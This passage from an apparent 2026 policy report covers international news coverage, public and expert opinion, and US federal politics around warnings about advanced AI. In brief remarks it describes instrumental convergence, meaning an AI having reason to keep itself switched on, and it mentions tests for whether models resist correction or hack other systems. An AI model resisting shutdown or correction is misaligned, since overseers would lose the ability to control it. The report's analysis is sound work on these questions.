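| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.6% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

Statistical tests showed differences between countries in every group of risks except privacy and security. Some of these may be differences between outlets rather than countries. South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic risks, which include inequality and the concentration of power, would fit the access framing, but it may also reflect the coverage of one outlet, the Daily Maverick, which published 72% of the South African articles. The Jerusalem Post published 71% of the Israeli articles. The American total includes 123 articles from Channel NewsAsia, which is Singaporean, and 26 from The Economist, which is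 British.

India's lower share for AI system safety is more reliable, because the Indian and American samples each contain more than a thousand articles. However, this group combines AI that pursues its own goals with AI that is merely unreliable or hard to understand, so a report about a chatbot's mistakes counts the same as one about extinction. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weak guardrails, and right-leaning ones about the end of humanity. Other parts of the warning are counted in different groups, such as a reckless race between companies (a socioeconomic risk) and the loss of human autonomy (a risk of human-computer interaction). The table therefore can't show how much each country's press wrote about loss of control.

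Neither study describes removing duplicate news agency stories. If newspapers in Delhi, Sydney and Johannesburg all print the same Reuters report about an American open letter, it counts as coverage from three countries. Counting this way is reasonable for measuring what readers saw, since the agency did spread the warning to all three, but it exaggerates how much local journalists took up the subject themselves.

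### Narratives and tone

Counting the risks an article mentions doesn't show how it presents them. In *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024) distinguish four narratives. Three correspond to the existential-risk warnings, the acceleration framing and the present-harms framing, although the accelerationists they describe also put existential risk close to zero. According to the fourth, "balanced risks", governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

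Oldenburg and Papyshev have no equivalent of the balanced narrative, although that narrative describes the Bletchley Declaration quite well. Gilardi and colleagues count unequal access as one of the immediate risks, so a researcher using their scheme would not identify it as a separate argument. According to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a Hertie School page about one of the co-authors, 46% of articles on generative AI were negative. Gilardi and colleagues call for research into where the narratives come from and how they develop. Hoes and Gilardi later ran experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), to test whether headlines about extinction distract people from immediate harms, as critics fear.

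*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) comes closest to a regional comparison of narratives. Piper and Pearman used two language models to extract the morals of 8,924 articles about AI, published by twelve English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. Morals about caution, such as risk, responsibility or privacy, were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in China, India and the Middle East. The gap fell to 5.0 points after they accounted for how negative each article was. North American outlets were also more negative in articles that mentioned AI but were mainly about something else (40.8%, compared with 15–25% elsewhere). Piper and Pearman conclude that most of the extra caution reflects a generally more negative press.

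This is plausible, but the adjustment may remove too much. An article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning, so controlling for negativity also removes some of the caution. The question in the appendix prompt is also about how the story represents AI. If the models answered the same question for the comparison articles, their answers would be a poor measure of the general tone of the news. The Middle Eastern outlets are Al Jazeera and two newspapers from the United Arab Emirates, so the results for that region can't be compared with the mostly Israeli sample of Allaham and colleagues.

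Coverage may depend more on the individual outlet than on the region. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which covers 18,032 English-language articles, attributes most of the variation in descriptions of AI as human-like to outlets and their editorial cultures. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) describes coverage in three leading American dailies as cautious but focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. This is consistent with the small share of coverage about existential risk in the larger samples.

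Comparisons of social media are scarcer. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and interviewed AI professionals. One of the three main debates they identify is whether to slow down or speed up AI development, but they don't compare countries. The Twitter posts end on 20 April 2023, after the letter calling for a pause but before the extinction statement.

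### News in other languages

English-language newspapers in Delhi or Beijing often write for educated or foreign readers, and studies of news in other languages sometimes give a different picture. In *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues (2026) examined 1,466 Spanish-language articles from six outlets up to October 2024. Before 2023, Chilean journalists were interested in what AI could do but worried about jobs, governance and human identity. From January 2023, as the warnings were spreading elsewhere, the coverage became more optimistic and focused on how universities and cultural organisations used AI. This suggests that not every country became alarmed after ChatGPT. But the researchers examined only the three largest topics of each period in depth and measured emotion by counting words, so they could easily have missed a small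 number of articles about extinction.

Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies were positive. Stories about companies probably rarely deal with extinction, so this figure is weak evidence of how Danish journalists treated the warnings. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) studies how Spanish digital newspapers describe AI risks when they report on the EU's law. National studies that select articles so differently are hard to combine. Researchers could apply one method to many languages by using *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion news articles with language and country labels.

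### The warnings of September 2026

Both datasets of Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024, before the breach of Hugging Face and the companies' calls for pacing. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the commercial media-monitoring firm CARMA, covers 6,006 articles from 45 markets, but only from January to June 2026. Evidence about how the media covered the September 2026 warnings from former AI lab researchers comes mainly from commentators.

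The danger of AI was the top story on the ABC, NBC and CBS evening news on 14 September, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Bonilla, who writes for the right-leaning site NewsBusters, accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears". In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) complained that the technology industry had talked the press into repeating doomsday claims. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) focused on AI's present harms, pointing to data centres and military AI. In Ireland, Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, thought the coverage left people without enough answers.

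Yaktu's *Les géants de l'IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026), a French digest that drew on 150 sources, used its headline and opening to report a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a joint supervisory body. It then quoted a former DeepMind researcher who said AI could kill everyone. One digest can't represent the French press, but it shows that an editor can present such a warning as a story about regulation.

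These articles also show that a writer can mention a warning without endorsing it. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o list the negative effects mentioned in each article without recording whether the writer believed in them, so Bonilla's and Bode's attacks on the warnings would probably count as coverage of existential risk. NewsBusters supplied 116 articles to the six-country sample, and some of the existential-risk coverage in right-leaning outlets may have been mockery. To separate a warning's supporters from its critics, researchers would have to record who makes each claim and whether the article accepts it.

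## What surveys and survey experiments show about the public and experts

Surveys measure what people think about AI risk, while counts of news articles show only what readers could have learned about it. People often report survey results as "worry about AI" when the questions were about different things. A person may feel uneasy about AI in general, expect it to destroy jobs, want the government to regulate it, want its development slowed, or believe it could cause a catastrophe. Only the last two are close to the precautionary warnings. For example, an office worker who expects software to replace her may want retraining or a stronger union and have no opinion about superintelligence.

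### Four international surveys of 2026

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, released results from 37 countries in September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) describes a mix of concern and excitement about AI, and pessimism about its effects on jobs and economic inequality. Five days later the polling company Gallup published its own 37-country results in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). The London consultancy Public First had polled 15 countries earlier in the year, as GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. The pollster Mandate surveyed nine countries, and the Social Europe commentary *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* gives the main results.

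The Pew medians in the table come from TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). A median of 37% means the share was above 37% in half of the countries and below it in the other half.

| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, published 17 September | 37 countries | Feelings about more AI in daily life | Median of 37% more concerned than excited, 41% equally both |
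| Pew, same survey | 37 countries | Jobs in the country over 20 years | Median of 46% expect fewer, 13% little difference, 9% more; 25% not sure |
| Gallup, published 22 September | 37 countries | Optimism and concern about AI | Optimism outweighs concern, but worry is high in the West |
| Public First, reported in June | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries | Whether AI will make society better or worse | US and Canada most negative, Nigeria most positive |
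| Mandate | Nearly 14,000 people in the US, Britain and seven other European countries | AI's present effects on society | Negative for 50% in the US, 46% in Britain, 35% in continental Europe |

None of these results measures support for regulation, support for slowing down or belief in a catastrophe.

The Pew and Gallup headlines seem to contradict each other. The choice of countries may explain part of this, but the questions probably matter more, because Israel was the only one of Pew's 37 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. In the American version of the questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel", and they could answer that they were equally concerned and excited. Without that middle answer, people would have to choose, and many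 might choose the optimistic answer.

People can also be worried and excited about AI at the same time. Ipsos (2026), an annual survey of 32 countries, found that 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited about it, so at least 8% were both.

General worry about AI and fear of job loss can also change separately. In the United States, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. But the share who expected fewer jobs rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026, to 71%. The difference is even clearer in South Korea. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share in the survey. A year later, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to reduce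 the number of jobs, which only Australia matched.

The American jump in worry came at about the time of the two open letters of 2023. Ipsos describes a similar sudden movement between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and little change since, but attributes it to hundreds of millions of people first hearing of ChatGPT. The surveys can't separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT. They do suggest that three years of summits and statements did little to make Americans more worried in general, at least up to the June 2026 survey, which came before the breach of Hugging Face and the autumn's warnings.

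### Why some countries worry more than others

National income is the most common explanation for the differences between countries. In Public First's results, the United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. TechSpot reports a similar pattern in the Pew results on jobs. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs (27%) than to reduce them (26%). In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common answer was "not sure".

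In many of the middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, mostly because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. This may also partly explain the gap between rich and poor countries, in which case some of the apparent optimism in poorer countries is uncertainty.

Another survey found the opposite pattern. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in *AI job fears vary across regions* that net concern about AI-driven job losses was highest in the Philippines (+61) and India (+40) and lowest in Estonia (−45) and Sweden (−44). Low-income economies as a group scored +7 and high-income ones −20. Both surveys can be right, because expecting a country to have fewer jobs isn't the same as fearing for one's own. A Swede may expect fewer jobs but rely on generous unemployment insurance, while a Filipino with no savings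 may fear for her income without any view on the national total. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found this gap within nine Western countries, where 45–66% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates but only 16–27% of workers feared for their own.

Income also can't explain why Americans and Britons are more negative than continental Europeans, who are about as rich. YouGov found the same divide when it compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with five Western European countries. Mandate's figures show that many continental Europeans haven't made up their minds. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

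Social Europe suggests that Europeans have had less exposure to AI's downsides. In Mandate's survey, some 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, about two to three times the share in European countries. The commentary adds that job losses attributed to AI have not yet begun in Europe. This explanation is plausible for data centres but doesn't fit Britain well, because people there are almost as negative as Americans. Another reason might be that news in English is more alarming, but the large media comparisons used only English-language articles and so can't test this.

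Exposure to AI seems to affect opinion differently from exposure to its harms. The more negative countries use AI less: 37% of Britons use a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 65% of Spaniards. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, part of an annual index of AI trends, reports that India and Nigeria rank highest both for trust in AI and for its use at work. But this doesn't show that using AI reassures people, since people who distrust it have less reason to use it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of the research, finds that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about particular risks. In Pew's 2026 survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more worried about jobs.

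A third explanation is trust in government, since people may worry less about a danger they expect their government to deal with. In 2025 Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. About half of Greeks were mainly concerned about AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of Americans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted the companies to manage it responsibly. These results fit the explanation, but a few countries are weak evidence, and people who already fear AI may judge every regulator more harshly.

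People in poorer countries may also hope for more from AI. GZERO Media links optimism in the developing countries that Public First surveyed to expectations of growth and wider opportunity. A Nigerian whose village has no doctor, for example, has more to gain from AI medical advice than a Canadian with a health service. But here too, optimism depends heavily on the question asked. Brazil was among the most positive countries Public First surveyed in 2026, although about half of Brazilians had told Pew a year earlier that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Brazilians may well expect AI to benefit their country and still dislike its spread through daily life.

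None of the four explanations fits all the countries. Hopes for growth and uncertainty about AI together explain much of the difference between rich and poor countries, but not the difference between English-speaking and continental European ones.

### Support for regulation and for slowing down

Surveys about regulation give more consistent results. Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation paid for a poll in nine countries. *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports widespread support for safety testing, a result that suited the government, which was about to host a summit on the subject. In April 2025, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, had 6,961 people surveyed in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States, and concluded that citizens don't want governments to weaken AI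 rules. But "regulation" can mean rules on privacy, fake images or discrimination as easily as rules on loss of control, so people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction would give the same answer.

Evidence on attitudes to slowing AI down is scarcer and mostly American. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February, and nearly two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly. They may not all want a policy to slow it, or agree on which one, and the survey doesn't show how many would accept a pause that delayed a new medicine.

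*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults wanted developers either not to build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, which is the strong form of the precautionary principle, or never to build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll is the most direct evidence of public support for restraint, but it comes from campaigners who also organised the open letters for a pause and against superintelligence, and "proven safe" is an attractive phrase when the question doesn't mention the drawbacks of restraint.

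Social Europe interprets the Mandate results as a demand for "rules, not bans". This may be right, but the commentary gives percentages only for people's attitudes to AI and their use of it, not for their support for rules or bans.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey experiment that made people choose between things they wanted. It was conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, at least 2,000 in each.

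Participants first rated how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was above the midpoint in every country. It was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa.

Each participant then compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each group of three, participants read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that field. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", was written by governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these three features randomly and independently so that they could measure how much each one affected participants' choices.

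Participants' strongest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56% against 44%. This somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. Where the purposes differed, the figures imply that participants chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

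| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, somewhat weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
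| India | Safety, modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Not statistically significant (p = 0.072) | Governments | National |

Chinese participants were among the most supportive of regulation but had the weakest preference for safety over innovation, so support for regulation doesn't necessarily mean support for precaution. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India want growth from technology, which is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it. China and the United States were the only countries in the study where the public didn't prefer international rules. This is bad news for supporters of a treaty, because these are the two leading AI powers.

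People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, cared more about safety. Left- or right-wing views made no difference to how much people cared about safety, and trust in government did not affect support for regulation. Participants with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than other participants. Since officials and politicians come mostly from this group, they may underestimate how much other people want safety.

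The experiment is limited evidence about the warnings. "AI harms" include a biased police algorithm as well as a system that nobody can switch off. Participants came from online panels, which probably miss many poor and rural people in India and South Africa even when researchers balance the sample by age, gender and education. Participants also weren't told what a safety rule would cost. So the results support the claim that people in most of these countries want rules that put safety first, including Americans, even though their federal government emphasizes innovation. They don't show that people want to stop AI development.

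### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Many supporters of the present-harms framing say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already causes. Public attention, regulators' time and research money are limited. A story about the end of humanity is more dramatic than one about a faulty system that cuts a disabled person's benefits, and the people that system hurts often have little access to journalists or ministers. Companies may also prefer to debate future machines, since rules for those cost them less today than rules for the products they already sell. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the Berlin-based civil society organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes a scenario of extinction or subjugation that "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". AlgorithmWatch sees such thinking affecting how resources are allocated.

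Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants different news headlines. Some presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others described its benefits. Participants then rated how concerned they were about various risks. If the argument were right about individual readers, those who had seen catastrophic headlines would have been less concerned about immediate harms than the others.

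The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, and their samples were large enough to detect fairly small effects. This is good evidence that readers who take an extinction warning seriously don't stop caring about discrimination or misinformation.

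But reading a few headlines once may not have the same effect as years of coverage. More importantly, attention is more limited than concern. A voter can be very worried about both extinction and biased algorithms, but a minister with one hour for AI has to divide it between them. The more serious form of the distraction argument is about ministers' time, newspaper front pages and budgets, which a survey experiment can't measure. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers suggests that safety didn't crowd out ethics in research, since ethics kept its share while safety grew. To test the argument for governments, researchers would have to track parliamentary time, staff and spending before and after a country took up the warnings. The argument would be stronger if a regulator moved its discrimination experts to a new team on loss of control, and weaker if its total budget grew and it kept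 both teams.

Extinction may also be a poor subject for persuading the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI with 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. It is meant to help campaigners, and the message that moves people to act isn't necessarily the one that persuades them most. Still, the result gives campaigners a reason to change the warning when they bring it to a new country. Those who need a large public following will probably talk about jobs and children, even if they are more worried about loss of control.

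### What experts think

On most everyday questions, experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of US AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. The figures are 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. Part of the gap may come from self-interest and self-selection, since people who expect AI to do harm are less likely to build a career on it.

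Despite this optimism, 78% of the 111 AI experts Severin Field surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is a fairly weak commitment, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably agree. Field found two broad groups of experts, one that regards AI as a tool people can control and another that regards it as an agent people may not be able to control.

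Field also asked the experts whether they knew certain ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system has reason to stay switched on whatever its goal. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining the basic concepts.

Concern could also lead to familiarity. An engineer who already worries about losing control of AI has a reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary, while a colleague who finds the worry silly has little reason to. Where people work may also affect both, because someone at a laboratory with a large safety team hears the terms and the worries together. Some experts may know the argument without knowing its name. With only 111 participants, the 21% figure would have a margin of error of about eight points even if they had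 been a random sample of the field.

Researchers could settle much of this by explaining the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts and comparing the two halves a few months later. If the informed half became more concerned, governments could expect that training their technical advisers would change the advice they give. If it didn't, experts would have to disagree for some reason other than not knowing the concepts, such as different judgements about how capable AI will become.

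## The United States: company warnings, state laws and federal resistance

Surveys record what Americans think about AI, but finding out what their governments did with the warnings takes a case study, which follows one country through a series of decisions. Such a study can establish the order of events and the reasons people gave for acting. It can seldom establish what caused a decision, because nobody can rerun the same years without the warnings, but the order of events can rule out some explanations. For example, President Trump set up voluntary testing of advanced models in June 2026, so the breach of Hugging Face in July can't have prompted it.

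Most of the companies, petitions and donors that spread warnings about advanced AI are American, but the federal government rejects the warnings. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The journalist Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to brief the Security Council the next day. France had organised that session to discuss malicious use of AI and loss of control.

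### Federal policy from Biden to Trump

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the furthest the federal government went in adopting warnings about advanced AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to impose reporting duties on developers of the largest models. Alongside this precaution, much of the order dealt with present harms in areas such as discrimination, privacy and jobs. But a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without Congress, and Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

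Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that large companies which ask for safety rules may want protection from competitors. He mostly attacked regulation and the motives of its supporters, and said little about whether anyone could lose control of an AI system.

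Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, extended the rejection to international bodies at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, arguing that bureaucracy and central control would hold the technology back. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, which was voluntary and contained no warning. Kratsios was evidently objecting to international authority over AI rather than to voluntary joint statements.

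The administration was less dismissive in practice than in its speeches. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and recommended research into how models work and how people can control them. The June 2026 order went further, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*, Cameron (2026) treats this as a reversal. But the reversal was limited. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), national security agencies could get early access to the models best at hacking, but companies could refuse and the government gained no power to block a launch.

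In August the White House finalised the framework for these tests, which measure hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The breach of Hugging Face may have sped up the work, but the June order had already called for it. The government had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests are. Public information suggests that officials accepted the part of the warning about AI being used to break into computers, which resembles a familiar security threat. There is less sign that they test whether a model would resist correction.

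### Trump's speech at the United Nations

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to open their laboratories fully to independent evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, while NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. Trump responded on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. According to Roytburg, Trump also mentioned Amodei by name and seemed to hint at penalties for AI companies.

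Ten days later Trump gave the UN a reason to disbelieve the warnings, saying they came from "the very same people" who had predicted that everyone would be dead in 12 years because of global warming. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) points out that the president was wrong to call climate change a hoax. The comparison also fails as an argument about AI, since one group's mistaken climate forecast would not show whether people can control an AI system. It is more effective politically, because Trump's supporters already have a settled view of climate warnings and he invited them to apply it to AI, which many of them had not considered.

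Ursula von der Leyen had made the same comparison in 2023 for the opposite purpose, when she proposed a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, which her audience largely trusted. In Acharya's theory of localisation, local actors adopt a foreign idea by attaching it to a belief their public already holds. Trump's speech suggests that politicians can reject an idea in the same way.

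In the speech, Trump also said that "we have to be careful", and Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Precaution is meant to prevent harm, but prosecutors usually act after someone has broken a law. Trump refused to "stifle growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He seems to believe the companies' claims about how powerful AI will become but to reject their warnings.

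### The accord and the new name

On 29 September, a week after the speech, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Each company is also to accept outside assessment and have an independent committee of its board review reports on these controls.

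The plan includes several things the open letters had asked for, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a comparison with a constitution in its headline. The comparison seems generous for a document nobody can enforce. Self-policing is supposed to catch security failures, but, as Duball notes, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach.

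Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. His view had changed little since Paris. By then the companies had asked for more, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who in July had complained about rivals' doom-laden talk, called the accord "a start".

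Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Trump said at the UN that he wanted the change because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

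The new name could cause confusion abroad. If the American government uses "super intelligence" for all AI, its officials will take a proposal to prohibit superintelligence in the campaigners' sense as a proposal to prohibit all AI, including ordinary tools such as spam filters. There is no evidence that Trump intended this, but it is an extreme case of reinterpretation, because a word that campaigners used for a danger has become a government's word for an industry it wants to promote.

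### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026, no federal law required developers to test frontier models for loss of control or let the government block a release because of that risk. The measures in place were the voluntary review, the framework for hacking tests and the September accord. Congress had also not overridden the states' AI laws.

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

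Two proposals from 2026 would have transferred the states' powers to Washington in return for stricter federal rules. One was a draft published on 4 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft runs to 269 pages and requires audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates worried about present harms opposed it too. A safety group worried about catastrophe also objected, telling Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

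The other proposal, from Senate negotiators, was stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block a release goes further than anything in the California or New York laws. But by the end of the month Congress was at an impasse, and Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change and the lack of consensus had made an earlier task force's proposals obsolete.

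The November elections may change this, because Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, though it won't end the patchwork of state laws. A federal law would need either Trump's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

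### The case for acceleration

Supporters of acceleration point out that delay means losing AI's benefits, and that one country's restraint doesn't remove the danger. If American companies wait for permission and Chinese companies don't, the most capable systems will come from China, and the United States will face whatever risks they carry with less knowledge and influence.

David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued against an AI regulator in August 2026. He called it "a DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices that license American drivers and have a reputation for slow service. He said models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, while China would not adopt the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture,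 meaning that it uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily meet.

His most serious point was about power. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize". Someone who believes every warning about AI's capabilities can still accept this reasoning. If a few licensed laboratories and a government agency decide who may use such a powerful technology, they gain enormous power over everyone else, and nobody outside the group can counter a mistake or abuse by any of them. With many developers and openly available models, others can expose a dangerous system and build defences against it.

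Sacks was responding to a post in which Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation. Amodei argued that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Several of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, while others cover only the most advanced models. This is a fair answer to the charge of regulatory capture, although a small company that succeeds will eventually lose its exemption.

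He also accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. He thought open models solve only part of this problem, since they need computing power too. If he is right, having no regulator isn't enough to satisfy Sacks's preference for distribution, because a country without AI rules could still end up with three or four companies in control.

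Kahn sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The last example doesn't answer Sacks, because a labelling rule hardly slows the training of a more capable model. The restaurant comparison is also imperfect, because food inspectors know what to look for, while nobody has an agreed test for whether a model will escape control. An AI regulator could therefore be slow and its decisions arbitrary.

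The administration's conduct is a better reply to the argument about central power. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the government stalled the release of its Mythos model. In June the administration also temporarily restricted foreign access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises. In each case the government exercised central control over frontier AI without a regulator's published criteria or a right of appeal under an AI law. Since the government can already do this, it may be less constrained without an agency than with one.

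The argument from competition is harder to dismiss, and "Pacing the Frontier" concedes that no country will slow down alone. But the argument is weaker against disclosure or security rules than against a halt, and its strength against a halt depends on how long the halt lasts. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. So at least one leading company judged that it could accept a short delay.

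### What California and New York require

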